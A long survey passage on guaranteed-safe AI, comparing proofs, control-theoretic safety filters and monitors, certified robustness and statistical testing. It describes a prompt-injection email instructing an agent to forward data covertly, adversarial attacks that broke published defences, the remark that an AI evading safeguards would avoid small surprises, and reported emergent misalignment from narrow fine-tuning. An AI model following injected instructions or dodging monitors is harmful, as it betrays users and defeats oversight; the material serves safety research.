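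Meijer, who has spent a career on languages and compilers, applies the gatekeeper idea to present-day AI agents. For example, an attacker might email a user whose agent summarises their messages, telling the agent to forward the summary to an outside address and not mention it. An agent that alternates between reading and acting may follow those instructions. Meijer would have the AI write its whole plan before it sees any email, and have a verifier check the plan against a rule that nothing from the mailbox may go in a message to an address outside the company. If an attacker gets the forwarding step into the plan another way, such as through a misleading description of one of the agent's tools, the plan fails the check, and the verifier doesn't have to recognise the trick or judge the AI's intentions.

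### Harm outside the program

Another of Meijer's examples shows how easily a policy can leave something out. A user asks an agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent plans to delete every text file because that takes fewer steps. This plan meets a specification that only requires the two files to be gone. The specification also needs what logicians call a frame condition, a requirement that everything else stay the same. This is easy to write for a file system, because a computer can list all its files.

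In the 2024 forum discussion, a commenter who described themselves as "a great proponent of proof-carrying code" called the AI proposals "wildly unrealistic" because nobody can list everything that an AI acting in the world should leave undamaged. The commenter did not object to proofs about a program's own behaviour. A program can come with a proof that it never overflows its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter even expected extensions of current techniques to prove a program's complete behaviour.

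The commenter then asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old version of the MySQL database on some server on the internet. Each request the program sends might be ordinary, and only a particular sequence of them would do the damage. A specification could forbid the program to affect anything, but then the program would be useless. To allow harmless effects and exclude harmful ones, the checker would need a description of how every system the program might reach would respond. Software is the easy case, because people can in principle know a database down to the last bit, while nobody knows a human body that well.

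This objection is stronger than the one from the halting problem because design for verifiability doesn't answer it. In the array example, the proof had to hold for every array and every number a user might type, so the author could assume the worst about the inputs and still succeed. Proponents of GSAI handle an uncertain world similarly, by overapproximation. But if the world model allows any server to fail in response to any message, then no message is provably harmless, and the only plan that passes is to send nothing. A useful proof has to assume that other systems won't fail in certain ways, and the unknown bug is a case where that assumption is wrong.

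Proponents can reply that the database should carry the proof. Omohundro said in the same discussion that the aim was to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which requires software without security holes. If the database's developers proved that no sequence of requests can corrupt it, nobody would need to prove anything about the programs that send the requests. That would again be a proof about one program under every possible input, which programming languages researchers know how to attempt. This is a good answer for software that people can replace, but it doesn't help with the human body, which nobody can redesign to withstand every virus.

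### Testing properties instead of proving them

Programming languages research also produced property-based testing, which takes less work than a proof. The programmer states a property, as for a proof, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that violates it. To test a sorting program, for example, the tool might generate a thousand lists, run the program on each, and check that the result is in order and contains the same items. The programmer doesn't have to write invariants or a proof, and a failed test provides a specific input to investigate.

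It can also miss rare cases. If a program fails on a single 64-bit number, a million random inputs have about one chance in 18 trillion of including it. An adversary who chooses the inputs may still find it.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, drew a different lesson from this work than the advocates of gatekeepers did. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for the Python language with about a million users, and thinks about verification as a ladder with four levels:

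- **Properties** are what should always, or never, be true. The array program should never read outside the array.
- **The specification** describes what the system does. The program returns the sum of the n items.
- **The implementation** is the code that does it, here the five lines with the loop.
- **Reality** is what happens when a physical machine runs the code and people act on the answer.

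Hatfield-Dodds considers every gap between neighbouring levels a substantial difficulty for formal methods. The testing library Hypothesis skips the specification and checks properties directly against the implementation. Necula's memory-safety proofs do the same, so a program can obey the memory policy and still compute the wrong sum. Unlike a proof, which covers every input, a test covers only some, but it runs the code on a real machine and can therefore reveal a fault in the compiler or chip even if nobody thought to model it.

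Someone who has mainly worked on proof-carrying code will naturally ask how to make more of a system checkable. The ladder raises a different question, which is where the failures that matter are most likely to arise. For a packet filter, many of them are in the implementation, and a proof about the code removes the dangerous ones. For an AI that gives medical advice, most are probably in the gap between any specification and reality. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the approaches used, but objects to GSAI because of the size of neural networks, doubts about the accuracy of world models, and the limits of verified tools as a substitute for general AI. Some researchers in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications, have also become critics.

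Property-based testing can at least probe the lowest gap, which no proof checker can do. Suppose a world model implies that a reactor vessel stays below 50 degrees under every permitted setting of its valves. Engineers can generate a thousand permitted settings, try them on the real vessel and measure the temperature. One reading of 51 would refute the model, along with every safety proof that relied on that limit, though a thousand readings below 50 would not prove the model sound.

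## What control theory teaches: keep the state inside a safe set

Keeping a reactor vessel below 50 degrees is ordinarily a control engineer's job. Control theory is the mathematics of feedback, in which a controller repeatedly measures a system and acts to correct it. Thermostats and autopilots both work this way. Engineers who design autopilots cannot forecast every gust of wind, so they have long assumed a limit on the gusts and given guarantees that hold within it.

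### Bounding what nobody can predict

Control engineers describe a system by its state, the list of numbers that determines what can happen next. For a drone, these include its position, speed and tilt. The next state depends on the current state x, the controller's action u and a disturbance w, which covers everything the controller neither chooses nor foresees:

next x = f(x, u, w)

The engineers don't need to know w, or even how likely its values are. They specify a set W of every disturbance they consider possible, such as all gusts up to 15 metres per second, and look for an action that works for the whole set. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe this as a game against an adversary who picks the worst disturbance in W. If J is the cost of ending up in a given state, the controller should choose the u that minimises

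max of J(f(x, u, w)) over all w in W

Such a guarantee holds even if a malicious opponent chooses the gusts, as long as none exceeds the limit. GSAI applies the same idea to AI with its overapproximating world models.

### Certificates and reachable sets

Engineers can often avoid calculating the paths a system might take. To show that it will settle at a target state, they look for a Lyapunov function, a formula V that behaves like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. If the target is 0, V must satisfy

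V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(next x) < V(x) until the system reaches 0

A marble that keeps losing energy ends up at the bottom, whatever route it takes. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that, like the marble's energy, keeps falling as a system settles. For a system that halves its state at every step, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. Ammann treats Lyapunov functions as the model for AI-made certificates because, like the proofs in proof-carrying code, they are much easier to check than to find. Where nobody could write one by hand, people might train a neural network to serve as one.

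A barrier function h keeps a system away from danger instead of drawing it to a target. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside, so the safe set is {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. The controller must not let h fall too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 2h. The system may approach the edge quickly from far away but only slowly from nearby, and at the edge it may not move outwards at all. If it starts inside the safe set, it stays there. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of AI in control systems, explains how engineers build a safety filter from this condition. Another controller, which can be a neural network that nobody understands, proposes an action, and the filter replaces it if necessary with the closest action that meets the condition.

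A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time. Engineers start with the states it might be in now and work out all the states it might be in next:

R(t+1) = {f(x, u, w) : x in R(t), w in W}, with u the action the controller takes in state x

The exact reachable set R(t) soon becomes a complicated shape, so engineers usually enclose it in a simpler, larger one, such as a box B(t). The box is an overapproximation, meaning R(t) ⊆ B(t). If the box contains no failure states, neither does R(t). If it does contain some, the engineers don't know whether the system is dangerous or the box is just too big.

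They can also work backwards from failure. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) defines the backward reachable set as the states from which the system will inevitably fail. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a car speeding towards a traffic jam. Accelerating doesn't cause a collision at once, but moments later no amount of braking can prevent one. To find such states, engineers calculate M(x), the smallest safety margin that the best possible driver would have from state x onwards. Leaving disturbances aside, it satisfies

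M(x) = min{h(x), max over u of M(f(x, u))}

If M(x) is negative the car is doomed, even if h(x) shows that it is still a comfortable distance from the jam.

### A gatekeeper for a trolley

Imagine an AI moving a trolley along a straight track. Its position x is the distance in metres from the middle, u is how far the AI tells it to move, and w is how far it slips:

next x = x + u + w

The trolley is safe while |x| ≤ 1, and the engineers assume that the slip w satisfies |w| ≤ 0.1. Their gatekeeper allows a move u only if |x + u| ≤ 0.9, because then |x + u + w| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. This proves that the trolley stays safe after any slip the engineers consider possible.

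Suppose the trolley is at 0.7. If the AI proposes u = 0.15, the trolley is heading for 0.85 and will stop between 0.75 and 0.95, so the gatekeeper allows the move. If the AI proposes u = 0.25, the trolley could end up at 1.05, so the gatekeeper blocks it. A safety filter would instead shorten the move to 0.2.

Now suppose the track is greasy and the trolley can slip by up to 0.3. The move that the gatekeeper allowed can take the trolley to 1.15, outside the safe set. The proof is still valid, and checking it again would not reveal the problem, because it assumes that the trolley slips by at most 0.1.

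The engineers could assume larger slips, but that would leave the AI less room to work in. With an assumed limit of 0.3, the gatekeeper allows only moves that aim within 0.7 of the middle. With a limit of 1.2, it requires |x + u| ≤ −0.2, which is impossible, so no action passes, not even standing still in the middle. For this purpose 1.2 is a vacuous bound, one that is true but too loose to rule anything out.

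People with this training tend not to be troubled by the objection that every model is wrong. Their own models are wrong too, and their guarantees hold as long as the error stays within the bound. They are more likely to ask whether anyone can find a bound that is larger than the real disturbance but small compared with the safe set. For a trolley, engineers can measure a few thousand slips and add a margin, but it is much less obvious that anyone can find such a bound for an AI that deals with people.

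The trolley's gatekeeper also checks only one step ahead, a flaw that no choice of bound would fix. Suppose the motor can move the trolley by at most 0.05 per step, while slips can still reach 0.1. Then 21 such slips in the same direction will take the trolley from the middle to beyond 1, whatever the AI does. The gatekeeper would keep allowing moves until the trolley reached a position with no allowed move left.

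### Backup controllers and monitors

Engineers make sure the system can always return to a safe state. In the simplex architecture, they use a simple, verifiable controller as a backup for a sophisticated one they cannot verify. The sophisticated controller runs only while the backup could still bring the system back to safety.

A self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its backup simply brakes, slowing it by 5 metres per second every second. If the safety system checks twice a second, the car covers another 10 metres between checks, so the AI may hold its speed only if the road is clear for at least 50 metres. The engineers don't have to prove anything about how the AI chooses its route, but they do have to assume a limit on how slippery the road can be, because on ice the same car might need 100 metres to stop.

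Ammann uses this architecture to answer the objections to GSAI that proofs about an AI's behaviour can't extend far enough into the future and that nobody can write down everything "safe" means. In Ammann's version, the verifier only has to check a short way ahead, over at least two steps. If it predicts that the AI would leave the recoverable region after two more steps, the backup takes over at the next step. The specification then only has to define the region from which the backup can recover, rather than safety in general. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar scheme, in which an AI may operate for a fixed period and must pass verification again before it continues.

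Relying on a backup controller works well for cars and electricity grids. It still requires a long-term proof, but the proof is about the backup, which is simple enough to make it manageable. Some uses of AI have no such backup. For example, if an AI has told someone how to make a pathogen, no controller can take the information back.

A runtime monitor adds protection by comparing what happens with what the world model allows. Ammann's example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained in simulation. Its makers found the contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber hardest to model, so they approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has proved a limit on its error. A monitor could detect when the real ball departed from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

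Control engineers see no contradiction in monitoring a system that comes with a proof, because the proof depends on a bound and the monitor tests that bound. If the trolley slips 0.12 from a planned position of 0.85, it ends up at 0.97, which is still safe, and the slip shows that the assumed limit of 0.1 is wrong. But if the first unexpected slip is 0.3, the alarm comes too late. So monitoring works best when a model's errors cause small surprises before large ones. An AI trying to evade its safeguards would have a strong reason to avoid those small surprises.

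### Doyle's warning about optimal controllers

Control theory has its own famous example of a design that is mathematically optimal but can fail in practice. By the 1970s engineers had a standard method for designing an optimal controller, known as LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian). It assumes that the system is linear, that the penalty to be minimized grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort, and that random noise follows a bell curve. The controller can't observe the whole state, so it estimates the state from noisy measurements and acts on the estimate. In the modelled system, no other controller achieves a lower average penalty.

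Engineers also want a stability margin, which is how far the real system can differ from the model before the controller makes it unstable. Theorists had proved that if the controller can observe the whole state, the system remains stable even when the controller's commands have twice their intended effect, or little more than half. Theorists didn't know whether any such guarantee held when the controller had to estimate the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," showed that no such guarantee exists in that case.

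Doyle's counterexample has only two state variables. He multiplied the controller's commands by a number m, which is 1 if the motor responds exactly as modelled. The system can be stable only if

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

Here f grows with the penalty on errors, and d grows with the noise that disturbs the system. If both equal 10, m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01 to satisfy the inequalities. A motor 1 per cent stronger than in the model makes the system unstable. Larger values of f and d shrink the margin towards zero, yet the controller remains optimal for its model. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) works through a version in which a difference of 0.07 per cent is enough to cause instability. Doyle also noted that the margins got worse under adjustments that engineers had often thought would make a design less sensitive to errors.

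This doesn't mean that every LQG controller is fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates how much error a particular design can tolerate, and Doyle himself advised testing each controller's margins. Doyle's result also encouraged researchers to develop robust control, which builds possible error into the problem from the start. Engineers still encounter fragile LQG designs. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), the pure LQG controllers had unacceptable margins, unlike the existing hand-tuned controller, so the researchers had to add a limit on fragility to the optimisation.

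Doyle's result is a warning for GSAI because a plan provably best in one exact world model may fail if the model is off by 1 per cent. It supports the proponents' insistence on using sets of possible worlds instead of a single best guess. It also explains why a control engineer who is shown a proof about an AI may ask how wrong the model can be before the conclusion fails.

### Safety filters for language models

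Some researchers trained in control have begun to apply these methods to AI that produces text. Bajcsy and Fisac propose treating a conversation as a system that must stay inside a safe set. The state is the AI's internal representation of the conversation, the action is what the AI writes, and the disturbance is what the person does next. For example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot recommends getting a bowl. Nobody has been harmed yet, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. As with the speeding car, a safety filter has to act before the danger is visible, so it would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

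Bajcsy and Fisac's filter resembles the simplex architecture. The filter has a fallback policy designed only to avoid catastrophe, and a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still keep the conversation safe after a proposed reply. If not, the filter replaces the reply. According to their theorem, the AI's internal state never enters the failure set if the monitor is accurate and the conversation starts in a state the monitor classifies as safe. This holds whatever the AI proposes and whatever the person does within an assumed range of behaviour.

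Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind from a small language model in *From Refusal to Recovery*, which Bajcsy and Fisac supervised. They trained it in simulation on the consequences of actions, such as collisions, rather than on examples of harmful text. In one test, the filter steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. The car reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-5, with almost no time to reason and no special training, failed in 59.4 per cent. In a shopping test, the filter kept the basket under 50 dollars from seven of eight starting baskets, the same number as GPT-4o.

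These results are useful, but they are empirical. Pandya and colleagues' method keeps the structure of a control-theoretic guarantee, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because they use the equation for M(x) as a training target and the network only approximates the solution. The filter's monitor flagged just 56 per cent of the proposed actions from which its fallback then failed to recover. They also needed a simulator that reliably reports when something has gone wrong, which few tasks outside driving and games have.

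### Where state, disturbance and safe set lose their meaning

Better training might reduce the approximation error. A deeper difficulty is that the terms in the theorems no longer refer to things engineers can measure.

A drone's state is a list of physical quantities. A language model's state is a list of learned numbers, and nobody has assigned them meanings. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove a theorem about such a state. They describe a language model as a smoothly moving system and steer it by adjusting its representation of the first token (roughly, the first word). A classifier scores the toxicity of the last token, and h is the distance of that score from a fixed limit. An ordinary barrier function lets h come arbitrarily close to zero, so they combine the two kinds of certificate in a barrier Lyapunov function,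 such as

V(h) = log(h / (h − ε))

V grows without limit as h falls towards a chosen margin ε, so a controller that keeps V finite also keeps h above ε. Singh and colleagues say that their guarantees apply to this model and score, not to a deployed language model, which works in discrete layers and generates words partly at random. The state also does not include the person reading the text.

For similar reasons, it is hard to set a meaningful limit on the disturbance, even in robotics. Seo and Bajcsy consider a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, using a world model learned from camera images. The egg may flip over if there is too little or too much oil, but the learned state has no entry for oil, so the engineers can't set a limit on it. They could instead allow for any small change to the numbers in the learned state, but such a change may turn an ordinary egg into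 a physically impossible one. A filter that has to guard against impossible cases becomes far too cautious, like the trolley's gatekeeper with a limit of 1.2.

Seo and Bajcsy solve this by letting the imagined adversary choose only among outcomes that resemble what the model has learned to expect. They use recorded data to set how wide that range is. In tests on a real robot arm, failures fell from 44 to 13 per cent, which is strong evidence that worst-case reasoning helps even in a learned world model. But a range fitted to data gives a statistical assurance for situations like those in the data, whereas the trolley's bound, if true, covers every case. Dalrymple and colleagues place a trained black-box simulator at only level 1 on their scale from 0 to 5 for world models.

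When the disturbance is a person, the bound has to cover everything that person might do. Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems can bound the other aircraft's thrust and angle of attack because those have physical limits. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to predict what people might plausibly do, and admit that traditional safety assumptions often make machines overcautious. No physical law limits what a person might do after reading a message, and critics have challenged proponents of GSAI to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

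The AI's words also change what people do. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, the filter gave written advice to a simulated driver who listened only if the advice seemed urgent. The researchers told the filter the correct manoeuvre, and it learned to stress the danger and put the instruction in capitals. Failures fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. The persuasion served a good purpose here, but it shows that the range of the disturbance depends on the AI's action, as if certain commands made the trolley's track more slippery. The mathematics can handle this if someone knows how the range changes, but nobody knows that for a very persuasive AI.

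The safe set is the hardest of the three to define. In Karnik and Bansal's *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), a classifier trained on safety datasets determines which internal states count as failures. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns its barrier functions from internal states labelled safe or unsafe. Robotics researchers do the same when they can't write a formula for failure. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), filters that work in a learned world model get their failure margin from a classifier trained on labelled observations. If the classifier is wrong, the boundary of the safe set is wrong too, and the controller can keep the system inside that boundary while the system is actually unsafe.

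Control engineers would normally bound the error in the score that defines the safe set. Singh and colleagues bound one part of it. Their method needs a smooth classifier, so they may have to replace the original with a smooth copy. If the two scores never differ by more than η, and the controller keeps a margin of ε on the copy, the original keeps a margin of at least ε − η. This works because a computer can evaluate both scores. Nobody has a comparable bound on the difference between a toxicity score and the harm a text does to its readers.

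Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem has the same limitation. Its failure set consists of the internal states in which the AI judges that the person may have been harmed. They chose this definition because a chatbot often can't observe harm directly, for instance if a remark distresses someone who doesn't say so. But if the AI fails to recognise a harm, the conversation can satisfy the theorem even though the person was harmed.

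Bajcsy and Fisac expect that, for the foreseeable future, safety filters for AI will probably offer only statistical assurances, because learned models are approximate. They contrast these assurances with the guarantees available elsewhere in engineering, under which a catastrophe is impossible unless a stated assumption fails. Their training led them to the architecture that proponents of GSAI favour, but they do not expect proof-like certainty from it when the system includes a person.

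## What empirical machine learning teaches: theory trails, so run the experiment

Machine learning researchers are used to the merely statistical assurances that Bajcsy and Fisac expect from safety filters. They choose a neural network's architecture and let an algorithm find the rule it follows, by adjusting the network's weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Then they measure how well the network does on examples it has not seen. Many of the field's most successful methods came from trying things out, and a mathematical explanation followed years later or not at all.

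### Networks that memorised noise

Theorists have long asked why a network that does well on its training examples also does well on new ones, an ability they call generalisation. The textbook answer was that a family of models generalises if it is too simple to fit arbitrary data. For example, if a straight line passes close to a thousand points, the points probably follow a real pattern, because no straight line passes close to a thousand random points.

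In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether this answer could apply to neural networks. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced all the training labels with random ones, so there was no connection between pictures and labels to learn. They then trained standard networks with their usual settings. One network with 1.6 million weights learned to give the assigned random label for every training image. On new images it scored 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing. When trained with the correct labels, the same network also scored 100 per cent on the training images, but 85.75 per cent on new ones.

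Other networks memorised the random labels too, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. Networks could also memorise labels for images of random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, one network learned 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories.

So these networks are flexible enough to fit anything, yet they generalise when the labels are real. An explanation that mentions only the network and the training procedure cannot account for this, because both were the same in the two runs. For example, theorists measure the flexibility of a family of models by its Rademacher complexity, R. In the simplest case, with only two labels, +1 and −1, it is

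R = average over random labels s of [the largest value of (1/n) Σ sᵢh(xᵢ) over all models h in the family]

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n training images, sᵢ is its random label and h(xᵢ) is the model's answer. If the family contains a perfect fit for every random labelling, R is 1. The standard guarantee is that, with high probability,

error on new images ≤ error on training images + R + a small term

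With R = 1, this guarantees only that the network misclassifies at most 100 per cent of new images, so the bound is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues expected R to be close to 1 for many real networks. They also removed the techniques that practitioners use to discourage memorising, such as a penalty on large weights. The score on new images fell from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent, so the techniques help, but far too little to explain generalisation.

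The experiment showed that the bounds, though true, couldn't distinguish a network that had learned to recognise cats from one that had learned nothing. Theorists have since derived tighter bounds, including some that aren't vacuous, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still discusses the result as part of a "generalization puzzle". People who know this history tend to expect another vacuous bound when they hear that GSAI will provide a quantitative guarantee. That expectation is reasonable for proofs about a network's weights, but less so for a proof about a program the network wrote, because such a proof doesn't depend on how the network generalises.

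### Defences that lasted until someone attacked them

Researchers had a similar experience with arguments about security. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini shows a photograph that a leading image classifier identifies as a tabby cat with 88 per cent confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the classifier identifies it as guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example.

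Finding an adversarial example takes little more than the method that trains the network. During training, an algorithm calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates the gradient for each pixel instead, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted by ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient. For example, a defence might pass each image through a cleaning step that has no gradient. The usual attack then fails, although the network behind the cleaning step is as easy to fool as before. Because a cleaned image looks almost the same as the original,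 Athalye and colleagues could run the cleaning step as normal but calculate the gradient as if the step did nothing. With this and similar techniques they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Four of the defences, used alone, left the classifier with zero accuracy under attack.

The two remaining defences used adversarial training, in which researchers attack the network throughout training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. The better of them kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was modest but no lower than its developers had promised.

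Carlini's talk includes a later case from a top computer security conference. The classifier scored 92 per cent on ordinary images and, oddly, about 100 per cent when its makers attacked it. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

This history could make someone more sympathetic to proof. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Their study left out two defences with provable guarantees, so it didn't show that proofs fail. But many machine learning researchers concluded instead that nobody should believe an argument for a defence until a skilled opponent has tried to break it. They didn't turn to proof because the provable defences performed much worse.

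### What a certificate costs

Researchers can score an image classifier under attack in two ways. Its measured accuracy is the share of test images it still gets right under the best known attacks. Its certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved that no permitted alteration changes its correct answer. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two.

The most studied test uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Without an attack, the best classifiers label nearly every image correctly. The best accuracy measured under attack is 74 per cent, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) achieved in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by training on 300 million artificial images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their network first on RobustBench,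 a public ranking that tests every entry against the same set of attacks. The best certified accuracy is much lower, at 40.39 per cent in the comparison by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

One way to obtain a certificate resembles the control engineers' boxes. The verifier replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes the range of possible outputs of each layer in turn. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is still above the highest possible score for anything else, no permitted alteration can change the answer. But the ranges widen with each layer and soon overlap, even if no real attack exists. Exact methods avoid this, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially. Melis and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its ranges narrow.

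They compared two networks with the same seven-layer architecture. They trained one against attacks and the other to be certifiable:

| Images | Largest change to a pixel, as a share of its full range | Attack-trained network, measured | Certifiable network, measured | Certifiable network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 30% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
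| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 0.4% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

In the 3.1 per cent contest, the proofs are surprisingly tight, with the certifiable network's certified accuracy within one point of its measured accuracy. The network gives up more in ordinary performance, getting only 53.69 per cent of unaltered images right, against 73.55 per cent for the attack-trained one. But the attack-trained network is almost impossible to certify. The verifier could not prove anything about the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit. So the gap between 74 and 40 per cent comes mostly from differences between the networks, including their size and training data, and only slightly from loose proofs. The failure to certify the attack-trained network supports Fisher and colleagues' advice against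 verifying existing code, but a machine learning researcher who has to give up 20 points of accuracy may well decide that the certificate isn't worth it.

Others build the guarantee into the architecture. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to design a network whose scores cannot change by more than L times the change in the image. If the winning score leads the next one by M, no alteration smaller than

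M / (L√2)

can change the answer, where the size of an alteration is its ordinary straight-line distance. The certificate takes a single run of the network. In one example, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of 0.07, while the specially designed network's answer was guaranteed up to 0.24.

This approach works poorly for the systems that worry people most. Language models are transformers, and standard attention layers have no finite L. Some researchers have replaced those layers with ones that do, and others have proved some facts about a small transformer, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for older types of image classifier.

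Certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a widely used certifier that declared a network robust on 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded. Researchers exposed the flaws while formally verifying a certifier of their own. A machine learning researcher might therefore want to test every certificate, while a formal methods researcher might want to verify the certifier.

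The specification in this contest also turned out to be faulty, though it is one of the simplest in machine learning and researchers had used it for years. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy will level off near 90 per cent however large the networks become, and that people score about the same on the altered images. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack changes the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. A network with a perfect certified score would have to keep answering "horse" where people no longer see a horse.

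Carlini fears that alignment researchers have chosen a harder version of the adversarial examples problem. After more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples, progress on CIFAR-10 had nearly stalled, even though everyone agreed on the goal and Carlini could check a new defence in about two days. For alignment, nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a chatbot explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the new problems across adversarial machine learning are likewise harder to define, solve and evaluate. Both criticisms apply to weak testing as much as to proof, and Carlini advises choosing a problem that doesn't require solving adversarial examples first.

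### The bitter lesson

The field's best-known statement of research taste is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit more computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and after a few years a simpler method that uses far more of it overtakes the system built on human knowledge. In chess, for instance, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

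To someone who has learned this lesson, a world model and a safety specification look like the kind of hand-built knowledge that loses. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini makes a related recommendation to use the simplest possible objective, even if another seems "mathematically pure", because a simple one is easy to debug.

Sutton's history is evidence about which methods perform best at tasks such as chess and speech recognition, but it doesn't show which methods make a system safe. Besides, a search for proofs is itself a general method that improves with more computation. The roboticist Brooks also disputes the history in his reply, *A Better Lesson*. He argues that the networks that transformed image recognition succeeded partly because people built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture.

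### Training that surprised the trainers

Experiments on language models have given researchers new reasons to distrust prediction. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model fine-tuned on examples that are harmful in one narrow way, such as bad medical advice, can give stereotypically evil answers to questions on all sorts of subjects, not just medicine. Experts surveyed before the result was known failed to predict it.

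Explanations came after researchers had found the effect by accident. The same work found that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for the network than misbehaviour confined to one subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards, which is a step towards a theory.

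In another surprising experiment, researchers instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes showed the same obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If so, the choice of fine-tuning method, which most people would consider a technical detail, determines whether a model picks up a trait hidden in its data.

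Machine learning researchers cite such results to show that no one can derive what training will do. But the failed survey is equally strong evidence against their own intuition, because experts who had run many experiments predicted no better than theory did. Testing would have caught the problem only if someone had asked the fine-tuned model about unrelated subjects. A proponent of gatekeepers can use the same evidence to argue for a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing what the model has learned.

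### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Testing does provide a guarantee of its own, and it requires no theory of the network. Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails 0.03 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent tests is about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. So if researchers run 10,000 such tests and see no failures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n tests is 3/n. The rule applies equally to a thermostat and to the largest language model, which is a large part of its appeal.

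A rate of 0.03 per cent may not be low enough. A model with this record could still fail 300 times a day if it answers a million requests daily. To show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion requests, researchers would need about three billion clean tests.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the model always treats rewordings alike. The researchers have effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit rises from 0.03 per cent to about 3 per cent.

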